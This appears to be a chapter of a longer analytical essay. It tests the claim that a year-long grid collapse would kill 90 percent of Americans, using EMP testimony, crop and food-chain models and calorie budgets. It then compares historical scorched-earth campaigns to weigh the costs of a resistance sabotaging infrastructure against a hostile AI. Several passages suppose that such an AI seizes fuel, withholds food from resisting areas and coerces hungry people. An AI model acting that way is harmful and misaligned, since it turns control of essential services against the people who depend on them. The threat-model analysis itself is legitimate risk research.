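The 90 percent claim comes from a debate about electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon exploded high above a country would release a burst of energy that could damage electronics over a vast area. People who warned of this expected the national grid to stay down for many months, and the death toll they predicted follows from the length of the outage, whatever its cause.

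In a speech to the House of Representatives, *Nuclear Electromagnetic Pulse*, Maryland congressman Bartlett (2005) recounted an exchange with Lowell Wood, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. Wood had compared an electromagnetic pulse to a time machine that would return the continent to the technology of a century earlier. When Bartlett remarked that such technology could not support the present population, Wood agreed: "The population will shrink until it can be supported by the technology." Neither man estimated how much the population would shrink.

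Three years later, Bartlett cited a death toll from an unpublished thriller, One Second After. The House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009) is the transcript of the July 2008 hearing at which he described the manuscript. In the story, 90 percent of Americans are dead a year after the pulse, and New York City has 25,000 people left. The hill towns of North Carolina lose 80 percent of their people. Bartlett asked William Graham, who chaired the commission Congress had set up to study the threat, whether this was realistic. "We think that is in the correct range," Graham replied. He said nobody had experience of such a loss in a country of 300 million, but that a tenth of the population, or 30 million, was probably about the number who could survive in a basically rural economy.

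People then repeated the figure without mentioning the novel. In *The EMP Threat*, a written statement to a House hearing, Pry (2015) warned that an electromagnetic pulse or an extreme solar storm could kill up to nine in ten Americans "through starvation, disease, and societal collapse". Pry directed a task force that campaigned on the issue. Physics Today's *Conservative media sustain alarm about a possible electromagnetic-pulse catastrophe* (2016) traced nearly the same words to testimony from 2014, which a Wall Street Journal opinion piece quoted two years later.

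In July 2015 James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, gave a Senate committee two estimates of how many people would die. According to Power Magazine's *Expert*, one was two-thirds of the population within a year or so, and the other was 90 percent. Woolsey said the commission's 2008 report dealt with the matter briefly, but he did not say who had made either estimate or how.

*An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019) reviews the congressional testimony, the commission's reports and the scientific literature. It found no published model behind the 90 percent claim and could not verify a primary source. It also said that the commission's chairman, Graham, had given no estimate of deaths in the testimony it cited. However, Graham had endorsed one at the 2008 hearing.

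### What the land once supported

Graham's argument needs a separate test, because a figure from a novel can still be about right. His 30 million survivors roughly match the 1860 census, which counted 31 million people in the United States. The result depends heavily on the year chosen for comparison. Wood's century-old technology, counted back from 2005, implies a population of about 84 million and a loss of a little over 70 percent. Woolsey's lower estimate would leave roughly the population of 1920, though nothing suggests that anyone calculated it that way.

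None of these populations was the most the land could feed. In 1860 settlers had not yet ploughed much of the Midwest and the Great Plains. By 1930 the United States had 123 million people, more than a third of today's population, and exported grain, although roughly nine in ten farms still had no mains electricity and most of them worked with horses. The country did have railways, coal and some tractors, but the comparison shows that farms can feed far more than 30 million people without a grid.

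Graham may also be too optimistic. Americans in 1860 had working horses and oxen, wells, wood stoves and the skills to use them, and over half the workforce farmed, compared with fewer than one worker in fifty today. People who suddenly lost electricity would not have these things ready to use, and it might take them years to rebuild the equipment. So the historical population gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many would survive. It also cannot be used to estimate how quickly the population would fall. A population shrinks to what its land supports only when its stocks run out, and the claim that this happens within a year needs separate evidence.

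### Harvests without fuel, fertiliser or pumps

Researchers call a worldwide failure of electricity and industry that lasts months or years a global catastrophic infrastructure loss. The most detailed study of what it would do to farming is by Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*. They divided the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres across and collected figures for each on the yield of corn, wheat, rice and soybeans around 2010. They added how much nitrogen and pesticide farmers applied, how much of the land they irrigated, whether they used machines, and the climate and soil. They then fitted a statistical model for each crop, of the form

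ln *μ* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *β*ₚ*x*ₚ,

where *μ* is the expected yield, each *x* is an input or a local condition, and each *β* is the strength of its effect. Because the left side is a logarithm, the effects multiply. For wheat, going from the most nitrogen to the least cuts the predicted yield by 45 percent, and doing the same with pesticides cuts it by 39 percent. A field that lost both would keep 0.55 × 0.61 of its yield, or about a third.

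To simulate the catastrophe, Moersdorf and colleagues changed the inputs and used the model to predict new yields. In the first year, farmers still have fuel for tractors, but they have no electric or diesel irrigation pumps and only about a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticide, from leftover stocks. From the second year, the fuel, fertiliser and pesticides are gone, and cattle pull the ploughs.

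In the first year, wheat yields fall by 37 percent, rice by 32, corn by 30 and soybeans by 15. In the second phase, wheat and corn are down 48 percent, soybeans 42 and rice 35. Yields fall most where farming is most intensive, by up to 75 percent in parts of Central Europe. African yields drop by about 26 percent in both phases, because many African farmers already use few of these inputs.

The model fits the data reasonably well, but some of its results are odd. For example, it predicts that rice would yield over 10 percent more without pesticides, which the researchers attribute to flaws in the data. A more serious problem is that the model relies on data from places that farm with few inputs today, where farmers have local seed, trained animals and a lifetime's practice. A farmer in Iowa who lost diesel and fertiliser in the same year would have none of these, so yields there could fall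 further than the model predicts.

Moersdorf and colleagues had no usable worldwide data on seed supply, crop varieties, farmers' knowledge, tools or the health and feeding of draft animals, and they expect most of these factors to make the real losses worse than their estimate. Seed supply matters especially for corn, since most farmers buy hybrid seed each year from large companies. Earlier researchers simply assumed a return to preindustrial yields and estimated a 60 percent drop.

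Fuel may run short sooner than the model assumes. The world's stored diesel would cover about 16 months of farm demand if nobody else used it, but hospitals and waterworks would need it for their generators from the first week.

### Dependence on synthetic fertiliser

Plants need nitrogen, but most crops cannot take it from the air. Factories turn it into ammonia for fertilizer, using a lot of energy, mostly from natural gas. When the factories stop, farmers have only the surplus from earlier production, which Moersdorf and colleagues estimate at 14.5 million tonnes of nitrogen. Yearly use is nearly 119 million tonnes.

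Manure would replace very little of the lost nitrogen fertiliser. The model assumes one working ox or cow for every five hectares, and an animal produces about 40 kilograms of nitrogen a year, or eight kilograms per hectare. European wheat fields today commonly get well over 100 kilograms per hectare. Soybeans lose the least in the first year because bacteria on their roots fix nitrogen from the air. Farmers could alternate them with grain to restore some nitrogen to the soil, as they did with clover and beans before fertiliser factories existed.

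Soil also holds some nitrogen from previous years, so the first harvest without fertiliser would probably be better than the third. The model does not include this decline after the second year.

### Trade and factory output

Some countries that keep most of their own harvest could still go hungry because they import grain. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) cuts each country's exports in proportion to its second-phase losses, so a country with a 30 percent smaller harvest exports 30 percent less. In the model, most countries lose between a quarter and a half of their food imports. The typical loss for wheat alone is 20 to 30 percent, but some African and European countries lose 40 to 60 percent.

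These figures are probably too low. Without electricity, ships, ports and payments would not work as they do now, but Jehn and colleagues say that they left these wider disruptions out of their model. They also assume that exporters share the loss evenly with their customers. A government facing hunger at home would be more likely to ban exports, as several have done in much smaller crises.

Damage to some factories also reduces output at others, because factories depend on one another for parts and materials. *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War* (Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger, 2024) estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could destroy 3 percent of the world's industry and reduce industrial output by 25 percent. The team extrapolated from historical cases, from major hurricanes to the Second World War, in which output fell by several times the share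 of industry knocked out. Jehn explains the method in *End time economics*, a 2026 Existential Crunch review of research on economies after a catastrophe.

If sabotage worked the same way, a resistance could not keep the harm to its own people in proportion to what it broke. Breaking a thirtieth of industry might cut all production by a quarter, including medicines and spare parts for the waterworks. But the estimate extrapolates from regional cases to the whole world, and it is for facilities that are destroyed. Shutting them down reversibly might do far less harm, provided they restarted before the stocks of parts ran out.

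### How long the food chain can be down

Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, come closest to testing the 90 percent claim. Their simulation links the electric grid, liquid fuel, the internet, transport and the workforce, and shows how failures in each reduce the food that reaches people. They checked it against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts, then applied it to the United States.

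They found that if the grid recovered within a few weeks or months, people would eat much less, but there would probably still be enough calories for everyone if the food were shared fairly. If recovery took a year and the outage covered most of the mainland, the result could be famine. Shortage thus turns into famine somewhere between a few months and a year. That is useful for a resistance to know, but Venezuela's blackouts were far shorter, and the team had no way to check the longer scenarios.

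"Famine" can also mean very different death tolls. Neither this simulation nor the crop model shows whether 2 percent or 50 percent of people would die.

### A calorie budget

A simple calorie budget helps distinguish deaths caused by failed harvests from deaths that happen while food exists elsewhere. Farmers worldwide now harvest roughly 1.2 billion tonnes of corn a year, 800 million of wheat, 520 million of milled rice and 370 million of soybeans. These crops contain between 3,300 and 4,500 food calories (kilocalories) per kilogram. The table divides the total calories among 8.2 billion people and applies the losses that Moersdorf and colleagues predict.

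| Crop | Calories per person per day now | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 1,460 | 1,020 | 760 |
| Wheat | 880 | 550 | 460 |
| Rice | 630 | 430 | 410 |
| Soybeans | 550 | 470 | 320 |
| All four | 3,520 | 2,470 | 1,950 |

Relief agencies plan on about 2,100 calories per person per day. The first year's harvest would cover that, and later harvests would fall short by at most 150 calories, not counting potatoes, cassava, sugar, palm oil or any other crop.

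This works only if people eat grain that now goes elsewhere. Moersdorf and colleagues put the four crops at 57 percent of the calories in the human diet. If the average person has about 2,900 calories a day available, roughly 1,650 come from these crops. The other 1,870 calories the crops produce go mostly to livestock, fuel, seed and waste. The modelled loss in the later years is 1,570, so in principle the diverted grain could cover it. Jehn and colleagues similarly describe livestock farming as a buffer, because it keeps large stores of grain that people could eat in a crisis.

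Some of the grain would never reach a plate. Without powered dryers and cold stores more of it would rot, rats would eat some, and farmers would have to keep back seed. Let *S* be the calories harvested per person per day, *w* the share lost after harvest and *N* the 2,100 that each person needs. The share of people the harvest cannot feed is then

*f* = 1 − *S*(1 − *w*) / *N*.

With the later harvest and no losses, *f* is 7 percent. If a third of the grain is lost, it rises to 38 percent. If the older figure of a 60 percent drop replaces the modelled yields and a third of the grain is again lost, *f* is 55 percent. Other crops would lower all three figures. Sharing food would too, because adults can live for months on somewhat less than 2,100 calories a day, although more of them then die of infections.

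Failed harvests alone could leave hundreds of millions of people worldwide without food, or billions on the worst assumptions, but not 90 percent of the population. Little of this would happen within the year that the claim allows. Moersdorf and colleagues cite estimates that global food reserves last four to seven months, and the first harvest after the catastrophe would be better than later ones.

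### The American budget

The 90 percent claim is about the United States, where crop losses would matter even less. American farmers grow about 380 million tonnes of corn a year, enough to give each of 340 million people 11,000 calories a day. Most of it now goes to animals, ethanol plants and export. A 48 percent fall in the harvest would leave 5,800 calories per person a day, and a 75 percent fall would leave 2,800. The harvest would have to fall by 98 percent for corn to feed only a tenth of the population.

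People would not thrive on a diet of mainly corn. Unless they treated it with lime or ash, as Mexican cooks do, they would risk pellagra, a vitamin deficiency that can kill. Soybeans, wheat and slaughtered livestock would help, and hunger would still be less severe than if there were no grain at all.

The main difficulty would be moving the grain from the Midwest to the rest of the country, where most people live. Feeding everyone 2,100 calories of corn a day would mean moving nearly 200,000 tonnes daily, or about 8,000 lorry loads. That is a small fraction of what American lorries and railways carry now, but it would still require fuel, drivers, reports of which towns had gone without food, and enough public order for the lorries to get there. The German study of a two-week blackout suggests that most of these would fail within days without outside help.

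On this budget, nearly all the deaths in the 90 percent claim would have to come from failed distribution, dirty water, lack of medical care, exposure and violence rather than from failed harvests. Around 80 percent of Americans live in places that the census counts as urban, including many small towns. To reach 90 percent, all of them and half of everyone else would have to die. That would require almost no food to reach any town for a year and almost nobody to leave for places that had food.

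Well-known estimates of famine after a nuclear war also depend on assumptions about food distribution. In 2022, Xia and colleagues estimated a very large toll, assuming that food trade would stop completely and that people would adapt only a little, as Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* explains. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a small non-profit that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, points out in *How catastrophes impact access to food* that famines often happen because people cannot get food that exists, for financial or political reasons.

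### Heat, water and order

Some deaths would come from heat rather than lack of food. Stone, Gronlund and colleagues (2023), in *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk*, simulated a blackout during past heat waves in Atlanta, Detroit and Phoenix, and estimated people's hourly heat exposure indoors and outdoors. The simulated multi-day blackout more than doubled heat deaths in all three cities. In Phoenix, where nearly every home depends on air conditioning, more than half the residents would need medical attention, compared with 3 percent in Atlanta.

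Wyoming Public Media's *Blackouts during heat waves could have dire public health consequences, study shows* (2023) reports a worst case of about 13,000 deaths in five days, or 1 percent of Phoenix's population. That is about 1,400 deaths per 100,000 people per week, some 200 times the rate in the 2003 New York blackout. The figure comes from a simulation of an extreme case that no city of that size has gone through, but it shows how much the toll can depend on the place and the month. Axios' *Heat wave and black out would hospitalize half of Phoenix residents* (2023) adds that reflective roofs on every building would cut the deaths by 66 percent, and shade trees along half the length of the streets would cut them by 27 percent, though a city would have to do either years in advance.

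No comparable model exists for water. A city that loses its pumps and treatment works for a month has to bring water in or move people out, and the number of deaths from thirst and disease depends on how quickly it does so. *Non food needs if industry is disabled*, a paper on ALLFED's site, found that people could improvise enough water treatment, heating and transport to meet the needs of nearly everyone in the short and medium term. This finding concerns what is physically possible, and assumes that people organise themselves to do it.

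Whether people would keep cooperating is the least studied part of the problem. In *Psychological Demand of Catastrophic Risk*, Stumpf-Biró, Frentz and colleagues (2026) point out that research on behavior in disasters usually assumes working institutions and a coordinated recovery. They propose a framework for how people's ability to function would decline through the stages of a long collapse. The framework is still theoretical and gives no rate at which cooperation would fail.

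### Feeding people without industry

Most of the practical work comes from ALLFED. *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights* (JuanGarcia, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which researchers turned a household oven into a wood-burning stove. Another study looks at using cars fuelled by wood gas, which is made by heating wood with little air, to generate electricity for critical services. ALLFED also began campaigning for a rule that would automatically pause American biofuel production in a global food shock, so that people could eat the crops.

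Farming without diesel is harder to arrange. American corn, soybean and wheat fields cover about 80 million hectares, so farmers would need 16 million working cattle at one animal per five hectares. The country has nearly 90 million cattle, but hardly any are trained to pull farm equipment, and hungry people would be eating them. Moersdorf and colleagues set aside the first year, while tractors still have fuel, for farmers to build wagons and tools, train animals and learn to rotate crops.

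If food could not be transported, people could move to regions with a surplus. According to the paper on non-food needs, refitting ships with sails would make this possible even in its worst-case scenario. But moving tens of millions of people would take months, and the regions with a surplus would have to accept them.

*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines the opposite disaster, in which all American crops fail while industry keeps working. Its author argues that large food reserves would give the country time to scale up factory-made food, even without foreign trade. A country might therefore have a better chance of surviving the loss of its harvest than the loss of its industry. After a year of sabotage, the same reserves would exist, but the country would lack the means to move and replace them.

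### Reasons to expect more deaths or fewer

Almost all of these models come from one small group of researchers. David Denkenberger, who co-founded ALLFED, is an author of the crop, trade, industry and food-chain studies. The group's mission is to persuade governments to prepare, which might incline it to stress both the danger and the effectiveness of cheap measures. The crop results have some outside support. Jehn and colleagues cite Ahvo and colleagues (2023), who separately studied the loss of farm inputs and also found that the countries with the most intensive farming are hit hardest. But the trade study takes its crop losses directly from Moersdorf and colleagues, so any error in their model would carry over.

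The models also describe a disaster without an enemy, such as a solar storm, after which everyone wants power restored. In a conflict with a hostile AI, a resistance would keep breaking what engineers repaired, and the AI might seize diesel or withhold food from areas that supported the resistance. The fighting would also make it hard for people to spend the first year building wagons. If it stopped most food from moving, the death toll in large cities could approach the novel's, even if grain bins a few hundred miles away were full.

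The main argument for a lower toll is that the outage would probably be smaller. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that the whole world loses electricity at once, which a resistance would be unlikely to achieve even if it tried. Regions with power could send fuel and grain to those without it, as the mainland did for Puerto Rico. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that spare capacity, alternative suppliers and emergency institutions can contain even severe disruption, which becomes catastrophic when it spreads and weakens those safeguards at the same time.

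An outage that began in July would be worse than one that began in October, because the previous year's corn stocks would be low and the new American crop would still need water, whereas by October the harvest would be in storage. The length of the outage matters more than any of this. In the food-chain simulation by Blouin and colleagues, people are hungry but could still be fed after a few months, while after a year they are in famine. A resistance that had destroyed the grid could not choose to end the outage in time to prevent that famine.

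## Scorched-earth history: people who destroyed what they lived on

Armies and governments have often flooded, burned or blown up land and infrastructure that their own people needed, though nobody has shut down a whole modern country to defeat an enemy. The laws of war still permit defenders to do this on their own soil in some circumstances. Such destruction sometimes saved a city or a country, but in other cases it killed hundreds of thousands of the defenders' own people and delayed the enemy by a few months at most.

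### Floods and fires that stopped an army

In 1574 a Spanish army besieged Leiden, a city in Holland that had joined the Dutch revolt. William of Orange, who led the revolt, persuaded the province's assembly to cut the dikes to the south so that a fleet of shallow-draft boats could reach the city across the fields. Farmers lost crops and pasture, and people at the time justified the flooding with the saying "better a spoiled land than a lost one." The water was too low for the boats for weeks, until a storm at the start of October pushed the sea inland. The Spanish left, and the fleet brought in bread and herring. By the usual estimate, about 6,000 people, a third of the city, had died of hunger and plague during the siege. That figure excludes any deaths in the flooded countryside, which nobody counted.

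Holland flooded its own land again in 1672, after Louis XIV of France had overrun most of the Dutch Republic in a few weeks. The flooded belt, which became known as the Dutch Water Line, ran from the Zuiderzee to the great rivers. The water was too deep to march through and too shallow for ships. Farmers with fields in the belt resisted, and the authorities used soldiers to enforce the flooding. The French halted at the water's edge. When the water froze in December, French troops set out over the ice, but a thaw drove them back, and they burned two villages on the way. The flood held the French off for 17 months, but they gave up Utrecht only in November 1673, when the armies of the Republic's allies were threatening their supply route along the Rhine.

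By late October 1914 the German army had pushed the Belgians into the last corner of their country, behind the Yser, a small river. King Albert's staff, helped by local men who knew the sluices, let the sea into the plain in front of the Belgian army. Within days the Germans gave up the ground they had just won, and the front there hardly moved for four years. Most people in the flooded villages had already fled the fighting, and no separate count of flood deaths exists. The flooding saved the army and a strip of territory, but most Belgians lived behind the German lines and gained nothing from it until 1918.

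Russia's retreat in 1812 is the most famous case and the hardest to judge. Napoleon crossed the border in June with more than 400,000 men. Russian commanders fell back, burning stores as they went, and in September they gave up Moscow, which most of its 270,000 people had left. Fire then destroyed about two-thirds of the city. Historians still argue over whether the governor, Fyodor Rostopchin, ordered it. Napoleon waited five weeks in the ruins for a peace offer and then turned back, and only a small fraction of his army got home. No reliable count of Russian civilian deaths exists, but thousands of wounded soldiers left behind in Moscow probably died there. Napoleon's central force had shrunk by more than half before it reached Moscow, mostly from hunger, heat, typhus and desertion, on roads that could barely have supplied it even through untouched country. That makes it hard to tell how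 much scorched earth contributed to the victory, though it gets much of the credit.

### The Irpin valley in 2022

The best-documented success is the Ukrainians' flooding of the Irpin river valley, north-west of Kyiv, in the first days of Russia's full-scale invasion. According to Modern War Institute's *Urban Warfare Project Case Study 12*, which draws on interviews with people who took part, the idea came from a Kyiv businessman who ran off-road races in the area. On the second day of the war, a government contact got him a meeting with Oleksandr Syrskyi, the commander of Ukraine's ground forces, who approved the plan at once. The river, normally 10 to 20 metres wide, became a lake more than 400 metres wide in places.

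The flood blocked only part of the valley. In the north nobody could cross it, even with pontoon bridges, but it ended just south of the village of Chervone. The Russians laid pontoons beyond that point and got enough troops over to mount a major attack on the village of Moshchun. CEOBS's *Examples of environmental harm in Ukraine*, from a group that tracks environmental damage in wars, gives the flood a bigger role, reporting that a second, larger release of water in March stopped further crossings there. On either account, the Russians faced other problems too. Ukrainian engineers blew up bridges, artillery shelled the crossings, and most of the Russian troops had brought supplies for only three or four days.

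The flood did little harm. CEOBS estimates that it covered about 46 square kilometres at its greatest extent and flooded around 70 houses in Demydiv, the worst-hit village. It reports no drownings. In The Irish Times' *‘We saved Kyiv’*, about a dozen villagers told a reporter two months later that the benefit outweighed their hardships, and one said that 50 flooded houses "isn't a big loss".

Residents lived with the loss for much longer than the battle lasted. *Dispatch from Demydiv* (Deprez, 2022) reported that in November much of the water was still there and residents were afraid it would freeze and crack their foundations. International Business Times describes a man who still had stagnant water in his basement after receiving about $540 in compensation. Officials were reluctant to intervene because they feared another attack from Belarus. Even so, none of the dozens of people with damaged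 homes had accepted the government's offer to resettle them. Their patience is weak evidence of how people would react to losing water and medicine for a result they could not see, because the residents had lost cellars and gardens and knew that Kyiv had survived.

### The Yellow River in 1938

China's Nationalist government tried the same thing on a far larger scale. In June 1938 Japanese troops were less than 50 kilometres from Zhengzhou, a rail junction from which they planned to advance south to Wuhan, the temporary capital. Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader, approved a plan to breach the Yellow River's dikes. Muscolino explains in *Yellow River flood, 1938-47*, a summary of his history of the disaster, that Chiang's officers expected that without the breach Wuhan would fall within days and China would probably surrender.

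The commanders knew they would kill Chinese civilians. The China Project's *Breaching the Yellow River and the horrors of war* (2023) quotes them writing that "the sacrifice will be great". To keep the plan secret from the Japanese, they warned only people close to the breach. The wheat was ripe, and many farmers stayed to save it. The government then blamed Japanese bombs for the flood and had soldiers and villagers pretend for the cameras that they were trying to stop it.

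World's Water's *China floods Yellow River to defend from Japan* gives estimates of the dead ranging from "tens of thousands" to "one million". A 1948 report reproduced by Muscolino put the dead at 893,303 across three provinces, or 4.6 percent of the population, and the displaced at 3.9 million. In Weishi County, 27 percent died. The historian Diana Lary, who wrote the fullest account in English, gives official figures that add up to 844,000, according to Dutch's *The Largest Act of Environmental Warfare in History*. Dutch, a retired professor of natural and applied sciences, found the local death rates consistent with those expected in other severe floods.

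Two Chinese researchers, Wang Zhibin and Bi Chunfu, estimated a lower total of 400,000 to 500,000 deaths. Critics of the 1948 figure say officials never explained how they counted and partly guessed the number for Anhui, the province with the most deaths. Drowning probably killed between 30,000 and 89,000 people. The rest died of hunger and disease, some of them probably in the Henan famine of 1942 and 1943, which also had other causes. As with Iraq after 1991, the deaths caused by one disaster can't be cleanly separated from those caused by the next.

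Historians also disagree about how much the flood helped China's defence. Wuhan fell in October, four and a half months after the breach. Muscolino writes that some scholars think the flood delayed the city's capture by several months, which gave the government time to move farther inland to Chongqing. Dutch calls the flood a marginal success and thinks the Japanese, who attacked up the Yangtze instead, were "barely even delayed". He adds that the water may have helped them by protecting their flank as they regrouped.

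If the flood accounted for all four and a half months gained, roughly 90,000 to 200,000 people died for each month. A defender of the decision could object that those months saved a government that was still fighting when Japan surrendered in 1945, and that the water helped keep Japanese armies out of the north-west. But Lary found that people in the flooded region were bitter at both the Japanese and the Nationalist government, and that the region became a prime recruiting ground for the Communists, who took power in 1949.

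People far from the flood found the sacrifice easier to accept. Dutch cites a New York Times report from that June that almost all Chinese people in Shanghai, well out of the flood's path, approved of it.

### The Soviet retreat of 1941

On 18 August 1941, as German troops closed in on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, the Soviet secret police blew up the hydroelectric dam on the Dnieper. The official in charge of Soviet power stations said the flood was meant as a weapon, the broadcaster RFE/RL reports, but it mostly hit civilians and Soviet troops. High ground on the right bank protected the main German force, while civilians downstream climbed onto roofs and into trees, according to the Jewish Memory and Holocaust in Ukraine Museum's *The Dnipro Hydroelectric Power Plant was blown up by Soviet troops*. Soviet soldiers were crossing the dam when it blew up, and the water caught other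 units downstream by surprise.

The Soviet government released no death toll at the time. Task & Purpose's *Russia has sabotaged Ukrainian dams before* says most historians accept a range of 20,000 to 100,000, while Engelsberg Ideas' *The mighty Dnieper's war stories* says estimates run from thousands to tens of thousands. Without an official count, both ranges are largely guesswork.

Zaporizhzhia held out for another 46 days, during which workers moved out almost all the equipment from its large factories. The museum says only that the flood "perhaps" slowed the Germans, so nobody knows how many of those days were due to the flood. The Germans had restored the power station by the following summer, according to Babel's *In 1941 USSR blew up the Dnipro HPP dam*.

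Destroying the dam was part of a general policy. In a radio speech on 3 July, Stalin had told people to leave the enemy no engine, no grain and no fuel. By the end of the year the Soviet Union had moved some 1,500 large factories east, where they later helped it outproduce Germany in weapons. It also evacuated millions of people, but around 60 million stayed behind, in places that had lost much of their food, transport and power. The German leadership planned to feed its army from Soviet farms and let the cities go hungry, so it took much of what was left. Historians cannot say how many people starved because of the demolition and how many because of the occupation, though the occupation was surely the larger cause.

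That November Stalin went further and ordered troops and partisans to burn villages behind the German lines so that the enemy would freeze, though the villagers would have frozen too. Being on the same side mattered little to someone about to lose a house in winter. At Petrishchevo, near Moscow, a villager guarding his property raised the alarm against Zoya Kosmodemyanskaya, an 18-year-old sent to set the fires, and the Germans hanged her.

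### The Xhosa cattle-killing

In 1856, the Xhosa of what is now South Africa's Eastern Cape began to destroy their own food. They had fought British and settler expansion for nearly 80 years. They had lost large tracts of land in the wars of 1812 and 1819, and in 1847 Britain annexed about half of what remained, as the historian Peires recounts. Then a lung disease that had arrived in 1853 on a ship carrying European bulls spread through their herds. One chief, Phatho, lost 2,400 of his 2,500 cattle.

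In April 1856 a Xhosa girl named Nongqawuse reported meeting two men long dead. They told her that witchcraft had defiled the living cattle, and that the dead would rise if the people killed all their cattle and stopped planting. The people were also to prepare by digging new grain pits and building new cattle-folds. Peires (1987), in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, argues that the prophecy made sense to people whose cattle were already dying and who saw disease in a herd as a sign of moral wrong. Sarhili, the Xhosa king, was at first reported to be killing only animals from infected herds, and he kept his corn. His support then helped the movement spread. When the promised days passed and nothing happened, many believers blamed those who had kept their cattle, and the killing went on.

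Over 13 months, about 85 percent of Xhosa men killed their cattle and destroyed their corn. Peires estimates that the Xhosa lost 400,000 cattle, 40,000 people starved to death, and at least another 40,000 left home to look for food. Daily Dispatch's *Disease and dispossession the catalyst behind great cattle killing* (2026) gives the same number of deaths and a slightly wider range for the cattle. By the end of 1857, more than 29,000 Xhosa had registered to work in the Cape Colony, often for the settlers they had been fighting. The colonial government gave away almost all their remaining land.

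Peires writes that the Xhosa's own actions abruptly broke their resistance. His earlier article *The Late Great Plot* instead attributes the final loss of their military capacity to the defeats of 1846 to 1853. Both accounts can be partly right, because a defeated people with cattle and land might have recovered and fought again, but after 1857 the Xhosa had little left to recover with.

The Xhosa believers expected to get back everything they destroyed, whereas people who scorch the earth usually mean to keep supplies from an enemy. A resistance could make a similar mistake if it wrecked a power grid in the belief that engineers would rebuild it within a month. The British didn't live on Xhosa cattle, so the whole loss fell on the Xhosa, and hunger then drove the survivors to seek work from the British. A hostile AI doesn't need food, and if it still controlled some food and transport after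 the sabotage, hungry people might have to accept its terms.

### Hitler's order and the people who obstructed it

On 19 March 1945, with Allied armies inside Germany, Hitler ordered the destruction of anything in the country that the enemy could use. The order covered railways, bridges, public utilities, factories and mines, according to The National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall*. The order, reprinted in German History in Documents and Images' *Volume 7. Nazi Germany, 1933-1945*, made the army responsible for military and transport targets and the Nazi Party's regional chiefs responsible for industry. It voided any contrary orders.

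Germans would have faced the next winter without power, coal or a way to move food. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *Hitler’s “Nero Order”*, Hitler told his armaments minister, Albert Speer, that German civilians' needs were unimportant because the best Germans had already died.

Speer had objected in writing the day before. According to The National WWII Museum, by the end of March he had persuaded Hitler to give him sole authority over carrying out the order, although Hitler realised that Speer would probably obstruct it. Army officers, local officials and factory managers also stalled. They expected to live in the same towns after the surrender, and many managers expected to run the same plants. Retreating troops still blew up a great many bridges, but most of Germany's industry and utilities escaped deliberate demolition.

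Speer's account of his own part is not fully reliable, because he told much of this story while on trial for his life at Nuremberg, and it helped him. He also said he had confessed his disobedience to Hitler at their last meeting, but the historian Richard J. Evans calls this claim "pure invention", according to the encyclopedia entry *Nero Decree*. The obstruction didn't depend on Speer alone, though. The order could work only if thousands of people destroyed their own workplaces, and most of them had nothing to gain from doing so.

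A resistance would face the same difficulty with less authority. It would have to ask pump operators and grid engineers to cut off their own families' water and power, and many would refuse unless they believed that the AI would otherwise kill them. Dutch railway staff stopped their own trains in 1944 when their exiled government asked them to, but a strike leaves the tracks in place. Refusal also protects people only when the sabotage needs many workers. At the Irpin, a few volunteers and one army engineer were enough, and on the Yellow River, soldiers dug while most of the people who would drown knew nothing about it. If AI systems had replaced the control room staff, there might be no one left who could refuse.

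### What the successes had in common

In the successful cases, the defenders ruined a limited area, their people had somewhere to go, the enemy was far from its supplies, and the crisis was short. The Yser and Water Line floods lasted longer than the others, but the land behind them stayed productive. The table gives the details that matter most for a comparison with a hostile AI.

| Case | Where people could go | Time until the enemy left | Deaths from the destruction |
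|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden, 1574 | Other towns in Holland | Two months | No count |
| Dutch Water Line, 1672 | Holland, behind the water | 17 months | No count |
| Russia, 1812 | The Russian interior | Under six months | No reliable count |
| Yser, 1914 | France and Britain | Four years | No count |
| Irpin, 2022 | Kyiv and western Ukraine | Five weeks | None reported |
| Yellow River, 1938 | Drier counties and the west | Seven years | 400,000 to 893,000 |
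| Dnieper dam, 1941 | The east, for those who got away | Two years | Thousands to 100,000 |
| Xhosa, 1856–57 | Colonial farms and neighbouring peoples | Never | About 40,000 |

The Yellow River flood covered some 13,000 square kilometres of farmland in the three provinces, nearly 300 times the area of the Irpin flood. A small flood could stop an army because the army had to cross that particular ground, but a hostile AI running in many countries could keep operating elsewhere if one region lost power. A resistance that wanted to hurt it would have to cut services over a much larger area, and deaths would rise with the area. A selective shutdown, if one were possible, would be the closest equivalent to the Irpin flood, because it would take away something the AI needs and people can do without.

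Retreat worked because the enemy held only part of the country. The Dutch kept their richest cities behind the floodwater, and the Russian army could draw on provinces that Napoleon never reached. China's government moved far up the Yangtze, but the villagers whose land it flooded could not all follow, which is one reason so many died. If an AI ran services everywhere, people could retreat only to places that need few services, such as villages with wells and wood stoves. Villagers could take in some relatives from the cities, but nowhere near everyone. If the AI controlled only some countries, people would have much more room to retreat, because the other countries could shelter refugees and send food.

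The comparison with an army is weakest on supply lines. Napoleon's soldiers and horses had to eat every day, and when they couldn't, they died or deserted. A computer without power stops, but it keeps its stored data and can start again when the power returns, perhaps months later. People can't go that long without food. A hostile AI would still depend on long supply lines, since computer chips and spare parts come from factories spread across several continents, and unless robots could do all the work, it would need people to run those factories. Refusing that work might weaken it over several years, but a population that had also wrecked its own grid would run out of food long before then.

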